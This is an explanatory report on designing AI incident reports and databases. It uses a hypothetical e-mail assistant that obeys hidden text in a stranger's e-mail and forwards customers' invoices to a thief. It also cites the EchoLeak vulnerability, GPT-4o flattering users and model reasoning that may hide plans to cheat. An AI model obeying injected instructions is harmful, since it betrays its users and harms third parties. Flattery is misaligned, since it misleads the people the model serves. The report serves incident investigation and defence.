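| People affected | Groups such as children or businesses, optional | People and organisations | Mainly users | Description compulsory; numbers of users and non-users optional |
| Cause | Link to the AI system compulsory | Detailed categories from the start | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Suspected factors compulsory, with an "unknown" box |

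The Commission is right to leave the root cause for the final report, but its focus on users would omit the hotel, which lost the most money. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the Commission does not define "end date". The deployer might switch off forwarding on 18 May while the thief keeps using stolen invoices for months. Sidhu and colleagues' own template uses the date the system returned to normal, which the deployer can at least look up.

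The best idea in their template is the choice between "known", "estimated" and "unknown", because it lets people report early without pretending to be certain. But the template doesn't offer this choice for model name and version, and most people harmed by a product can't identify the model inside it. The template also requires the reporter's full name, which may deter an employee who fears for their job.

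### Who can supply each field

In the table below, "at once" means the source can usually give the information in its first account of an incident. "Later" means it first has to search its records or ask somebody else. "Rarely" means it usually doesn't have the information or won't release it. The marks are judgements, since published studies have measured only a few cells.

| Field | Press | Affected person | Deployer | Developer |
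|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| Dates | Later | At once | Later | Later |
| Harm | At once | At once | Later | Rarely |
| Number of people affected | Later | Rarely | Later | Rarely |
| Model and version | Rarely | Rarely | At once | At once |
| Configuration | Rarely | Rarely | At once | Later |
| Logs | Rarely | Rarely | Later | Later |
| Cause | Rarely | Rarely | Later | Later |
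| Exposure | Rarely | Rarely | Later | Rarely |

The press is good at reporting what happened and who suffered, but public databases that depend on press reports share its weaknesses. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) provides the most useful count of missing fields. It examined 202 records of privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Fifteen records (7%) lacked a stated cause, 18 (9%) lacked a stated consequence, and 14 (7%) were missing the source that had brought the incident to light.

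The figure for causes is low mainly because the researchers defined a cause broadly enough to include "abuse of AI tools" and a company's failure to obtain consent. A record of a fake nude photograph could count as having a cause without any explanation of why the image generator produced it. Only 25 of the 202 incidents (12%) had a technical cause, such as a malfunction or bias. The researchers did not code model versions, settings or logs, so their study can't show how many records lacked them, but the share is probably much higher than 7%.

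Incident dates have also been imprecise. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of three public databases and found that two recorded only the year of an incident. An investigator needs the day, and preferably the hour, to find the right log, though the year may be enough for a chart. Later articles and court papers sometimes give a more exact date.

**The affected person** is often the first to notice. Victims and the general public disclosed more of the 202 incidents than any other group, while developers and the organisations using AI disclosed few. The bakery's owner can copy the time from her sent folder and say what she lost. She can name the assistant but probably not the model, and she cannot know that eleven other businesses had the same problem.

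Companies with good monitoring need such people too. In a cloud-service study by Yan and colleagues (2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents. If the same share held for a deployer, 383 of every 1,000 incidents would begin with a person describing a problem, and an engineer would then have to find the matching log.

A conversation or message ID makes that search much easier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that users who send feedback to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the logs. Every product that runs an agent should have a button that copies this ID. The hotel would have no ID to copy because it never used the assistant, so its report form should have fields for the fake bill and the name of the supplier on it.

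**The deployer** is the only source in the table that can usually supply every field, three of them at once and the other six later. It knows the settings, the tools and usually the model version from the start. It can then search the logs to find the start date and the other eleven businesses. But it learns about the €38,000 only if the bakery or the hotel reports the loss.

The deployer is also the only realistic source for exposure, which is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. It can count how many customers had forwarding switched on and how many e-mails the assistant read. The OECD's closest criterion is "breadth of deployment", whose options include a company or city, a sector or country, and several sectors or countries. A product with 2,000 customers across a country could fall into the same category as one with 20 million, so the criterion is little use as a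 denominator.

**The developer** knows the model best but is furthest from the harm. It may receive the deployer's instructions and list of tools with each request, so it may be able to recover part of the configuration from its logs. It won't normally see what happened to the forwarded invoices. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven AI companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described a way to trace downstream outputs or uses, though the companies may do more than they publish. The developer's first account can also come very late, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

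Voluntary reporting doesn't reliably fill these gaps. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that voluntary systems in other industries can suffer from missing and incomplete reports, even when those reporting have some legal protection. They suggest requiring core developers to report and allowing everyone else to. The table supports also requiring deployers to report serious incidents, because only they can provide the exposure data, and the press can count the people affected only in the cases it covers.

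### Why causes are the hardest field

An incident can have several causes, and different people may be able to fix each one. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data and the surrounding program), contextual factors (such as the task, tools and information the agent was given), and "cognitive errors" (such as misreading a request). The last term describes how the agent's behaviour went wrong and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

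System, contextual and cognitive factors all contributed to the invoice theft. The system factor was the deployer's filter, which matched only phrases from an earlier test. The contextual factors were the hidden text and the assistant's permission to forward mail without approval. The model also made a cognitive error by treating a stranger's text as an instruction. A form that allows only one cause would force the reporter to leave out two of these kinds of factor, possibly including the forwarding permission, which is the easiest to change.

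Public databases rarely have enough information to separate such causes. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm. The first happened after another vehicle braked unexpectedly, and the second after the autonomous vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A database could put both in the same category, although an engineer would need to fix a different problem in each case.

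The investigator needs three kinds of evidence. Some of it belongs in the report, and the company should keep the rest until somebody asks for it.

| Evidence | What it could settle in the e-mail case | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Whether the assistant read the hidden text before it forwarded the invoices | A redacted extract | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
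| System details | Whether a recent update weakened the filter or the model | Exact version, harmless settings such as temperature, links to public documents | Change logs, program code, training details and a secure way to test the model |
| Tool information | Whether forwarding needed the customer's approval | The tool's name, version and powers | Every attempted action, every error, and the tool's state before and after |

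The third row is easy to overlook. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots. These won't show, for example, that the customer agreed in an earlier session to share data, so someone has to recover that from the browser or the customer's account.

Public accounts of EchoLeak, the real vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that resembles the invoice theft, leave out details needed to explain it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that a malicious e-mail got past the product's defences, but not whether the model mistook the hidden command for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better separation of instructions from other text might help in the first case. In the second, the model would also need to be trained to refuse. To determine which happened, an investigator would need the e-mail, the model's intermediate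 text and a record of what Microsoft changed.

Even the company that built a model may not know for certain what caused an incident. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. If an incident form had required one confirmed root cause within days, OpenAI would have had to guess.

A model's written reasoning can help because it sometimes contains a false assumption or a plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this text doesn't always match the process that produced the action. For much the same reason, Anthropic had to withdraw some of its claims about what Claude believed during the break-ins. An investigator should therefore treat the reasoning as a clue and test it by rerunning the incident.

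The test is simple if the deployer has kept the attacker's e-mail and the old version of the product:

1. Load the e-mail into a test mailbox with invented invoices and run the assistant 200 times.
2. Delete the hidden text, leave everything else the same, and run it another 200 times.
3. Compare how often the assistant forwards the invoices.

Suppose the forwarding happens six times with the hidden text and never without it. If the text made no difference, all six failures would occur in the runs with the text only about 1.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the text triggered the forwarding. The investigator can repeat the comparison with a better filter or with compulsory approval for forwarding to see whether either change would have prevented the theft. These comparisons don't explain why the model obeys hidden text at all. To find that out, the developer has to examine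 the model and its training.

### Keeping enough evidence

The best evidence of an incident is often deleted before anyone asks for it. As of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation, according to Ezell and colleagues. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing by default. These terms may have changed, but a 30-day limit would be too short for an incident that took as long to discover as the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI disclosed to the Australian government after 84 days.

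Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer when an investigation needs them or when an agent does something risky, such as making purchases. The e-mail assistant's deployer could reasonably keep complete logs for 30 days and a short record of each forwarding command for a year. This record would include the time, the message number, the product version and whether the customer approved the command, but not the e-mail's text. As soon as anyone reports an incident, the deployer should suspend deletion of the related logs.

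For a small deployer, storage costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping complete logs. At roughly 40 kilobytes per e-mail, logs for 100,000 e-mails take up only 4 gigabytes. A developer that handles a billion requests of that size each day would need 40 terabytes a day, so it has more reason to be selective. A customer that doesn't want the developer to store anything could keep the logs on its own servers and agree to preserve them after an incident.

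**Privacy** is a stronger reason to delete logs. The e-mails contain names, prices and perhaps medical or family matters from people who never agreed to use the assistant. Replacing names with codes doesn't always hide who they are. Every neighbour could identify "Customer 17, a bakery that supplies bread to the only hotel in town". Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data disguised in this way. They also acknowledge the conflict between collecting as little as possible and keeping enough to trace an incident.

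The compromise is to send an extract and restrict access to the full log. In this case, the extract needs only the hidden instruction, the forwarding command and the times, with the addresses masked and the invoices left out. Investigators who need more can read the full log on the deployer's system, which records who opened it. To make later changes detectable, the deployer can submit a cryptographic hash of the log (a short string that would change if anyone edited the file) with the first report.

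**Trade secrets** cause a similar dispute between developers and regulators. Gailmard and colleagues argue that companies use trade secrecy to withhold information that regulators may need to write effective rules. But developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods and code from competitors, so a public form should not ask for either.

Developers can answer many useful questions without revealing such secrets. They can say whether the model changed in the month before the incident, which safeguard should have stopped the action and whether they have reproduced the failure. More sensitive answers can go into a confidential annex that only the authority reads. For the most serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine the model on the company's premises or through a specially built connection, so the company doesn't have to hand over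 a copy.

Outsiders can still learn from confidential reports. People in aviation can report mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, and receive protection from some penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. The system publishes anonymised reports and had collected more than a million when Turri and Dzombak wrote about it. An AI authority could likewise publish a summary of each confidential report after a fixed period, with the affected people and the secret details removed. Without such a rule, a company could use a confidential annex to hide an embarrassing cause.

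Another problem is that **outputs don't always repeat**. The attacker's e-mail works only 3% of the time, so an engineer who replays it once will probably see nothing wrong. That is no reason to reject the report, because the evidence that the assistant forwarded the bakery's invoices is the saved log. Replays can only show how often the same input produces the same behaviour.

To make the replays useful, the deployer should save the complete input, the exact model version, the temperature and any random seed (the number that starts the random choices). A hosted model may still give different answers with the same seed. The developer should keep any version involved in a serious incident available to investigators until the case is closed, even if it withdraws that version from general use.

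### A first notice and a follow-up

These limits all favour a two-stage form. The first notice should take about ten minutes to complete and accept "unknown" for everything except what happened. It is mainly meant to alert somebody and stop the deletion of evidence, though a legal deadline may also determine when it is due. The follow-up comes weeks later and covers the log search, the cause and the exposure. Sidhu and colleagues recommend giving the first report a number that later ones repeat, so that readers don't mistake an update for another incident.

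An affected person needs an even shorter version that covers what they saw, when they saw it, which product it was in, what they lost, and whether they can attach the message. If the bakery's owner files this first, whoever runs the tracker can ask the deployer to add its information under the same number.

In the example below, the deployer files the notice on the day the owner complains.

| Entry | First notice, 18 May | Follow-up, 15 June |
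|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The deployer's security manager, with a telephone number | Same person, same report number |
| Event | Assistant forwarded three invoices to an outside address without the customer's request | Hidden text in e-mails triggered the forwarding; a mail server had blocked an earlier attempt |
| Dates | Noticed 18 May (known); began 4 May (estimated) | Blocked attempt 27 April, thefts 4–6 May, forwarding switched off 18 May (all known) |
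| Harm | Confidential invoices leaked (known); money lost (unknown) | 36 invoices stolen and €38,000 paid on a fake bill (known); other frauds (unknown) |
| People affected | One customer (known); others (unknown) | Twelve customers and one hotel that was not a customer (known) |
| Model and version | Assistant 2.2, with the model's name and exact version (known) | Developer confirms that the model had not changed since March |
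| Configuration | Forwarding switched on, no approval needed (known) | Filter recognised only exact phrases; default temperature (known) |
| Logs | Deletion suspended; hash attached | Redacted extract attached; full logs open to investigators |
| Cause | Unknown | Hidden text, weak filter and forwarding without approval (known); why the model obeyed (unknown) |
| Exposure | Unknown | 400 customers received the attack; 1,600 of 2,000 had forwarding switched on; about 100,000 e-mails a month |

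The early notice preserved the record of the blocked attempt. With a 30-day limit, the log from 27 April would have been deleted on 27 May, two days before the bakery's question about its unpaid bill led the hotel to discover the fraud. If the deployer had waited to file until it knew the financial loss, it would have lost the evidence that somebody had tried the attack a week before the first theft.

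Two entries in the follow-up are still unknown. The twelve customers may find more fake bills when they chase late payments, so the deployer should ask them again after a month or two. Only the developer can investigate why the model followed the hidden text, and its findings should go into the same record, even if the deployer has already fixed its own product.

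## Turning reports into consistent records

By mid-June, the agency that received the deployer's two notices about the stolen invoices also has a complaint from the bakery, a newspaper article and a letter from the hotel's lawyer. These documents describe the same theft with different dates, losses and names for the product. An editor has to turn them into one record that other people can find, count and compare with similar cases.

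The agency could start from the rules of the AI Incident Database, whose editors do this work by hand. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes between a report, which is a source document, and an incident, which is the editor's short account of an event. The database records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

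### Deciding what a report describes

An editor first asks five questions about a report:

1. Did a specific event occur?
2. Did it involve an AI system, even if nobody has named the exact model?
3. Did the system help cause the harm, or would much the same harm probably have happened without it?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

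If ordinary access controls fail and expose data that a company collected to train a model, the case fails the third question. A chatbot outage usually fails the fourth, even if it draws thousands of complaints, unless it has a worse effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

To decide whether an event counts as a near miss, the editor has to find out what prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, the event counts. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The blocked e-mail of 27 April counts because the bakery's mail server stopped it. If the assistant's own filter had stopped it, the editor would probably have left it out.

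The next decision is whether the report belongs to an existing record. These documents all concern stolen invoices, but they need different treatment:

| Document | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tester's paper reporting 6 failures in 200 trials | Issue (the database's term for a hazard) | Nothing happened outside the test |
| The first newspaper article about the theft | New incident | It describes a specific event and a loss |
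| The hotel's lawsuit against the deployer | Add to the same incident | It is a later stage of the same event |
| An article about another thief using the same trick on a florist | Variant of the first incident | The event is new, but the system, cause and harm are much the same |
| An article about a similar theft through a competitor's assistant | New incident with a link to the first | The system is different |
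| A survey in which 4% of small firms say an assistant leaked their invoices | Issue | It describes a pattern without identifiable events |

Searching before creating a record prevents most duplicates. The editor should search for the companies, the product, the place, alternative spellings and any distinctive phrase. If a duplicate gets through, the editor keeps one record and redirects the other's number to it so old citations still work.

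Company and product names cause a similar problem. A tool in the database suggests pairs of similar names to merge, but the names may belong to a parent company and its subsidiary, or to a company and its product. Editors can't undo such a merge through the ordinary interface, so they should open both entries before merging them.

### Events without clear boundaries

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies several kinds that don't fit neatly into a single record.

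A translation program or chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, and writing a full record for each would be unmanageable. Recording the repeats as variants reduces the work, but editors still need enough detail to tell the events apart. One of the database's records concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of such investigations often group the crashes together and omit the technical details needed to separate them.

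Other harms are spread over many people and years. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, although each family's case could be a separate incident. One record with a field for the number of families is more practical, but a count of records then gives the scandal the same weight as a single car crash, which affects far fewer people.

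Some cases have no identifiable individual victim. For example, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues say the database includes such cases, though these are perhaps the hardest to compare with others. The 2026 guide tells editors to file a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no actual events. An editor could reasonably file the YouTube case as either an issue or an incident.

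A campaign and a single event within it can also have separate records. The invoice theft could have one record for the attack on 400 customers and another for the fake bill, which has its own date, victim and loss. The editor should link the two and explain in a note why both exist. Separate records for all twelve robbed businesses would add little unless something distinctive happened to one of them.

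### Recording dates and doubts

A record should give the date of the harmful event or, for a longer episode, of the first harm. The publication date is a last resort, but if the newspaper article of 5 June is the only source, the editor may have to date the theft to June. Once the deployer's follow-up shows that the first invoices leaked on 4 May, the editor changes the date to 4 May and can add a note about the blocked attempt in April.

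Editors of the database write "reportedly" or "allegedly" when facts are disputed, and they don't guess which company built an unnamed model. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify the incident or remove it.

Some uncertainty in incident records is unavoidable. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies can lose logs or have them destroyed, so even a mandatory reporting system will have gaps. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system, so the third intake question always requires some judgement.

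### Choosing a taxonomy

A taxonomy is useful only for the question it was built to answer. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main ones into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm followed. The invoice theft gets different labels from each:

| Taxonomy | Question | Labels for the invoice theft | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | What harm occurred, and could anyone observe it? | Tangible: €38,000 lost. Intangible: confidential invoices exposed | Establishing that an intangible harm occurred |
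| Goals, Methods and Failures | What was the system for, how did it work, and why did it fail? | Summarising e-mail; language model; obeyed hidden text | Misuse in which the technology worked as designed |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, was it intentional, and was it before or after release? | Human, intentional, after release | Events with several actors |
| MIT domain | What kind of risk was it? | Security attack, fraud or loss of privacy | Events that fit several categories |

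An agency that compensates victims needs the harm labels, while an engineer looking for similar faults needs the technical causes. The MIT domains are better for an overview. A tracker can use all of them, but each extra taxonomy adds work and disagreements.

The technical causes are the least certain part of an incident record. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, illustrate their approach with a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The annotator gets the system's goal, translation, from the news report, then uses earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge to work out the system's likely method and the likely causes of its failure. These causes include limited training data, which an outsider can infer but not confirm.

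Each label is therefore marked "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51.32% of the labels were potential, so anyone who ignored the distinction would be treating educated guesses as facts about half the time. The distinction also makes records easy to update. In the invoice theft, "weak filter" would be a potential cause while the newspaper was the only source, and a known cause after the deployer's follow-up.

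Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators had to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. By 2024, 214 of the database's roughly 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had labels for goals, methods and failures.

### Automated news clustering

The OECD monitor handles far more news than a few editors could read. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its supplier processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into clusters, which the OECD calls events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI, and screening them at three minutes each would take people 50 hours.

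Since November 2024, language models have done the screening:

1. A small model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest.
2. The models also classify each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three articles by different outlets.
4. The program finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

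The majority rule in the second step can mislabel an event. Suppose two early articles say that the e-mail assistant could expose customers' invoices, and a third reports the hotel's loss. The monitor would label the event a hazard because two of the three articles describe one. A human editor would give more weight to the article that documents the loss.

Late news is a bigger problem. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A human editor would add the hotel's September lawsuit to the existing record, but the monitor could list it as a second theft unless its similarity check matches it to the first.

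*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error by comparing automated merging with records that people had put together. For 351 real incidents, the program produced 476 clusters, or 36% too many. It also matched reports about different events. In a test on pairs of reports, including deliberately similar ones about different events, only 51% of the pairs it matched described the same event.

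The rule for combining matches can matter even more. If report A matches B and B matches C, a loose rule puts all three together, even if A and C have nothing in common. In an early experiment, this rule produced a cluster of more than 260,000 reports. The final version adds a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. This prevents giant clusters but splits some real incidents across several clusters. It seems best to let the program propose matches and have a person decide on any merge that involves serious harm.

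### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two editors who follow the same rules can still choose different labels. The share of identical labels is easy to calculate but can overstate how reliably they apply the rules. If 90% of incidents are minor, two people who rate every incident "minor" without reading it will agree all the time.

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. For ordered categories, such as low to high severity, quadratic weighted kappa also penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In this invented example, two reviewers rate ten incidents. The number in brackets in each cell is the count expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each rating.

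| First reviewer | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 (3.0) | 1 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) |
| Medium | 1 (1.8) | 1 (0.6) | 1 (0.6) |
| High | 1 (1.2) | 0 (0.4) | 1 (0.4) |

The first reviewer chose "low" five times and the second six times, so chance would put 5 × 6 / 10 = 3 incidents in the top left cell. A disagreement of one level costs 1 point and a disagreement of two levels costs 2² = 4. The reviewers have three small disagreements and one large one, which cost 7 points. The same calculation with the numbers in brackets gives 12.6 points, so

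kappa = 1 − 7 / 12.6 ≈ 0.44

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives about 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Researchers often call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

With so few incidents, one rating can change kappa a lot. If the first reviewer had rated the incident in the bottom left cell "medium" instead of "high", kappa would have been 0.63, even though the reviewers would still have agreed exactly on six of the ten incidents.

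### The MIT pilot

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the most detailed test of automated classification, a very small pilot that compared eight models with two people who had backgrounds in AI research.

The two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, using only the database's reports and the same instructions as the models. The sample contained one incident from each of the seven MIT domains, plus a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

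Before that discussion, their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels, which run from minimal to unacceptable. The report suggests several reasons, including incomplete incident reports and differences in the reviewers' experience. These were the models' results with the original instructions:

| Taxonomy | Ratings per rater | Models compared with the agreement between the two people |
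|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, for ten types of harm | 100 | Several matched or beat it |
| EU risk level | 10 | Much worse; four of the eight scored below zero |
| Cause | 30 | All eight beat it |
| Domain (7 categories) | 10 | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain (24 categories) | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

The standard for severity, 0.31, is low, so beating it is a limited achievement. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that beat it most clearly, but it was also the least consistent. Over three runs on the same incidents, it repeated its classifications only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. Even a consistent model can be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake.

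The comparison also favours the models, because the pilot measured them against the consensus but measured the two people against each other. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of incidents and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on at most 68%. A model that matches a correct consensus 75% of the time would score higher than that, despite being less accurate than either person.

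The four negative scores on the EU risk levels suggest that those models assigned the levels no better than chance, not that they systematically reversed them. With ten incidents, a model that guessed at random would score below zero about half the time. The Act's levels depend mainly on what a system is for, so the e-mail assistant is not high-risk despite the hotel's loss. A report about an accident may not mention that purpose. With much more data, Zhang and colleagues' five model set-ups still chose the right level only 50% to 54% of the time.

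The MIT researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where a model had disagreed with the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and all five together. With the clarifications combined, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had produced the clarifications. Retesting the e-mail filter on the delivery notes it was trained on had the same problem. Choosing the best of six versions also favours one that scored well by luck. The result shows that the errors on these ten incidents could be corrected. The researchers plan a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking.

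Zhang and colleagues report a higher kappa of 0.74 between experts on 2,285 incidents, but those experts were correcting labels that a model had generated. People who start from the same suggested label will probably agree more than people who start from the raw reports.

Narrower questions may make records more consistent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared a model's labels with people's on two specific topics. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For AI chatbots, it was 0.81 and 0.68. These averages come from only three to six pairs of raters per topic and a single run of one model. One perfect score may have resulted from a rater seeing the model's labels.

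### Dividing the work between software and people

Software can safely collect articles, suggest possible duplicates and draft labels, because an editor can correct these later. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues correctly identified whether the harm occurred before or after release at least 91% of the time. This may not show that the task can be automated, because most incidents occur after release and a program could score well by nearly always answering "after".

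At least for serious incidents, two people should each judge severity, legal risk level and disputed causes, and write down their judgments before discussing them or seeing the model's. If they can't agree, a third person can decide, but the tracker should keep the original judgments because they show which definitions need revising.

For everything else, disagreement between models can help decide which reports people read. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes classifying each incident three times and keeping the categories that appear at least twice. This removes some random errors but not a mistake the model makes every time. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) instead had three different models vote on 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement as a sign that the classification was uncertain. The models could also answer "out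 of scope", so they didn't have to classify a biased hiring tool as a language model vulnerability.

Suppose three models label 1,000 incidents a month and disagree on 250. Two people each read those 250, plus a random 100 of the 750 on which the models agree, because otherwise nobody would notice the mistakes that all three models share. At five minutes per incident, this takes them about 58 hours in total. If they find five wrong labels in the sample of 100, about 38 of the 750 are probably wrong, and there could be as many as 84.

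The reasons for each label are also worth keeping. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the MIT tracker that stored a short justification with every decision. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's, and the justifications usually showed what had gone wrong.

### Keeping categories comparable

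Taxonomies change as new kinds of harm appear. Mylius described 23 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy in April 2025, the June 2026 pilot used 24, and Zhang and colleagues used 25. Adding a category can create a false trend. Suppose a tracker recorded 100 cases of fraud last year and then moved fraud committed through hijacked agents into a new category. This year it records 70 cases of fraud and 50 in the new category. Fraud seems to have fallen by 30%, but under the old definition it rose by 20%.

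The best remedy is to reclassify the old records under the new categories, which language models make much cheaper. The OECD is doing this with its records from before November 2024, and MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model and instructions. But a new model can shift the totals even if the categories stay the same, so the tracker should first run the old and new versions on the same few hundred records and have people check the differences.

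Editors' corrections can also change the totals. Merging two names for one company, for example, raises that company's count without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to note the date of their data, and editors to plan large clean-ups and record every change. Each label needs a similar record, including the taxonomy version, the person or model that chose the label, and the date. The tracker should also keep the old label beside the new one, so that someone who finds a sudden rise in fraud incidents can check whether the definition changed that month.

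## Sharing incident records between agencies

One agency's record of the invoice theft may be accurate but leave out most of what the government knows about it. The hotel would probably report the fake bill as a crime, the bakery might complain to a consumer agency, and the deployer might report a cyber incident. Three agencies would have records of the same theft, each under a different number, possibly without anyone noticing the connection.

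### What US agencies already collect

Five federal agencies receive reports that may describe AI incidents, though most of them began collecting reports for other reasons. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what each kind of reporter can usually tell.

| Agency | What it collects | Who usually reports | How AI involvement might show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle crashes and defects | Manufacturers and drivers | Companies have to report certain crashes of automated vehicles separately |
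| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices | Mostly manufacturers | The reader has to know whether the device contains AI |
| CISA | Attacks on computer systems | The organisation attacked | The victim may see the intrusion but not the agent behind it |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Complaints about fraud and business practices | Consumers | The consumer has to notice it and mention it |
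| FBI | Internet crime | Victims | The victim of a cloned voice may think it was real |

Searching these collections for "AI" and adding up the results would not give a federal total of AI incidents. The search would miss the hotel's complaint, because the hotel saw only a fake bill, and it could include a complaint from a customer who blames "the AI" for an ordinary billing error. It would also count an event twice if two people reported it to different agencies.

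The quality of the reports depends on who has to file them and how clear the rules are. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, because the law requires them to. A legal duty can evidently produce a steady supply of reports, but most accounts of a device's failure then come from its maker. When NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or gave misleading answers. One later issued a recall for the problem NHTSA had identified.

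Companies also use exemptions. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts of such data even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The main problem with incident reporting in cybersecurity is duplication. Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, and some of the requirements overlap.

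In China, companies are the first point of contact. A rule from August 2023 requires generative AI services to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. Wei and Heim count this as a reporting mandate for AI incidents, but it leaves out many kinds of harm. The government would probably not hear about the bakery's invoices this way, because the assistant leaked private documents but did not write anything illegal.

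### Seven design choices in nine industries

The table uses Wei and Heim's seven choices to compare NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System with the usual pattern in systems that companies must use by law.

| Choice | NASA's aviation system | Typical mandatory system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety | Holding companies accountable |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to a body that does not regulate them | Companies to their regulator |
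| Type of incident | Safety | Safety or rights, seldom both |
| How far the risk has developed | Mostly hazards and near misses | Serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Required by law |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | The regulator knows who reported |
| What happens next | Warnings and shared lessons | Audits or regulatory action |

The study covered nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems try to serve both goals in the first row of the table, because the goals usually require opposite choices in the rows below. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway has useful information for other pilots. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and can punish mistakes, so the pilot has a good reason not to tell the agency.

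The FAA therefore handed its voluntary reporting system over to NASA, which has no power over airlines, and involved the industry in the design from the start. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Using a non-regulator has another advantage, because a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports when a high number would make it look bad at its job.

A neutral operator is not enough, though. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

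The AI industry may be closer to rail than to aviation in this respect. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Legal protection might persuade some people to report. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them, though they might not act as they said.

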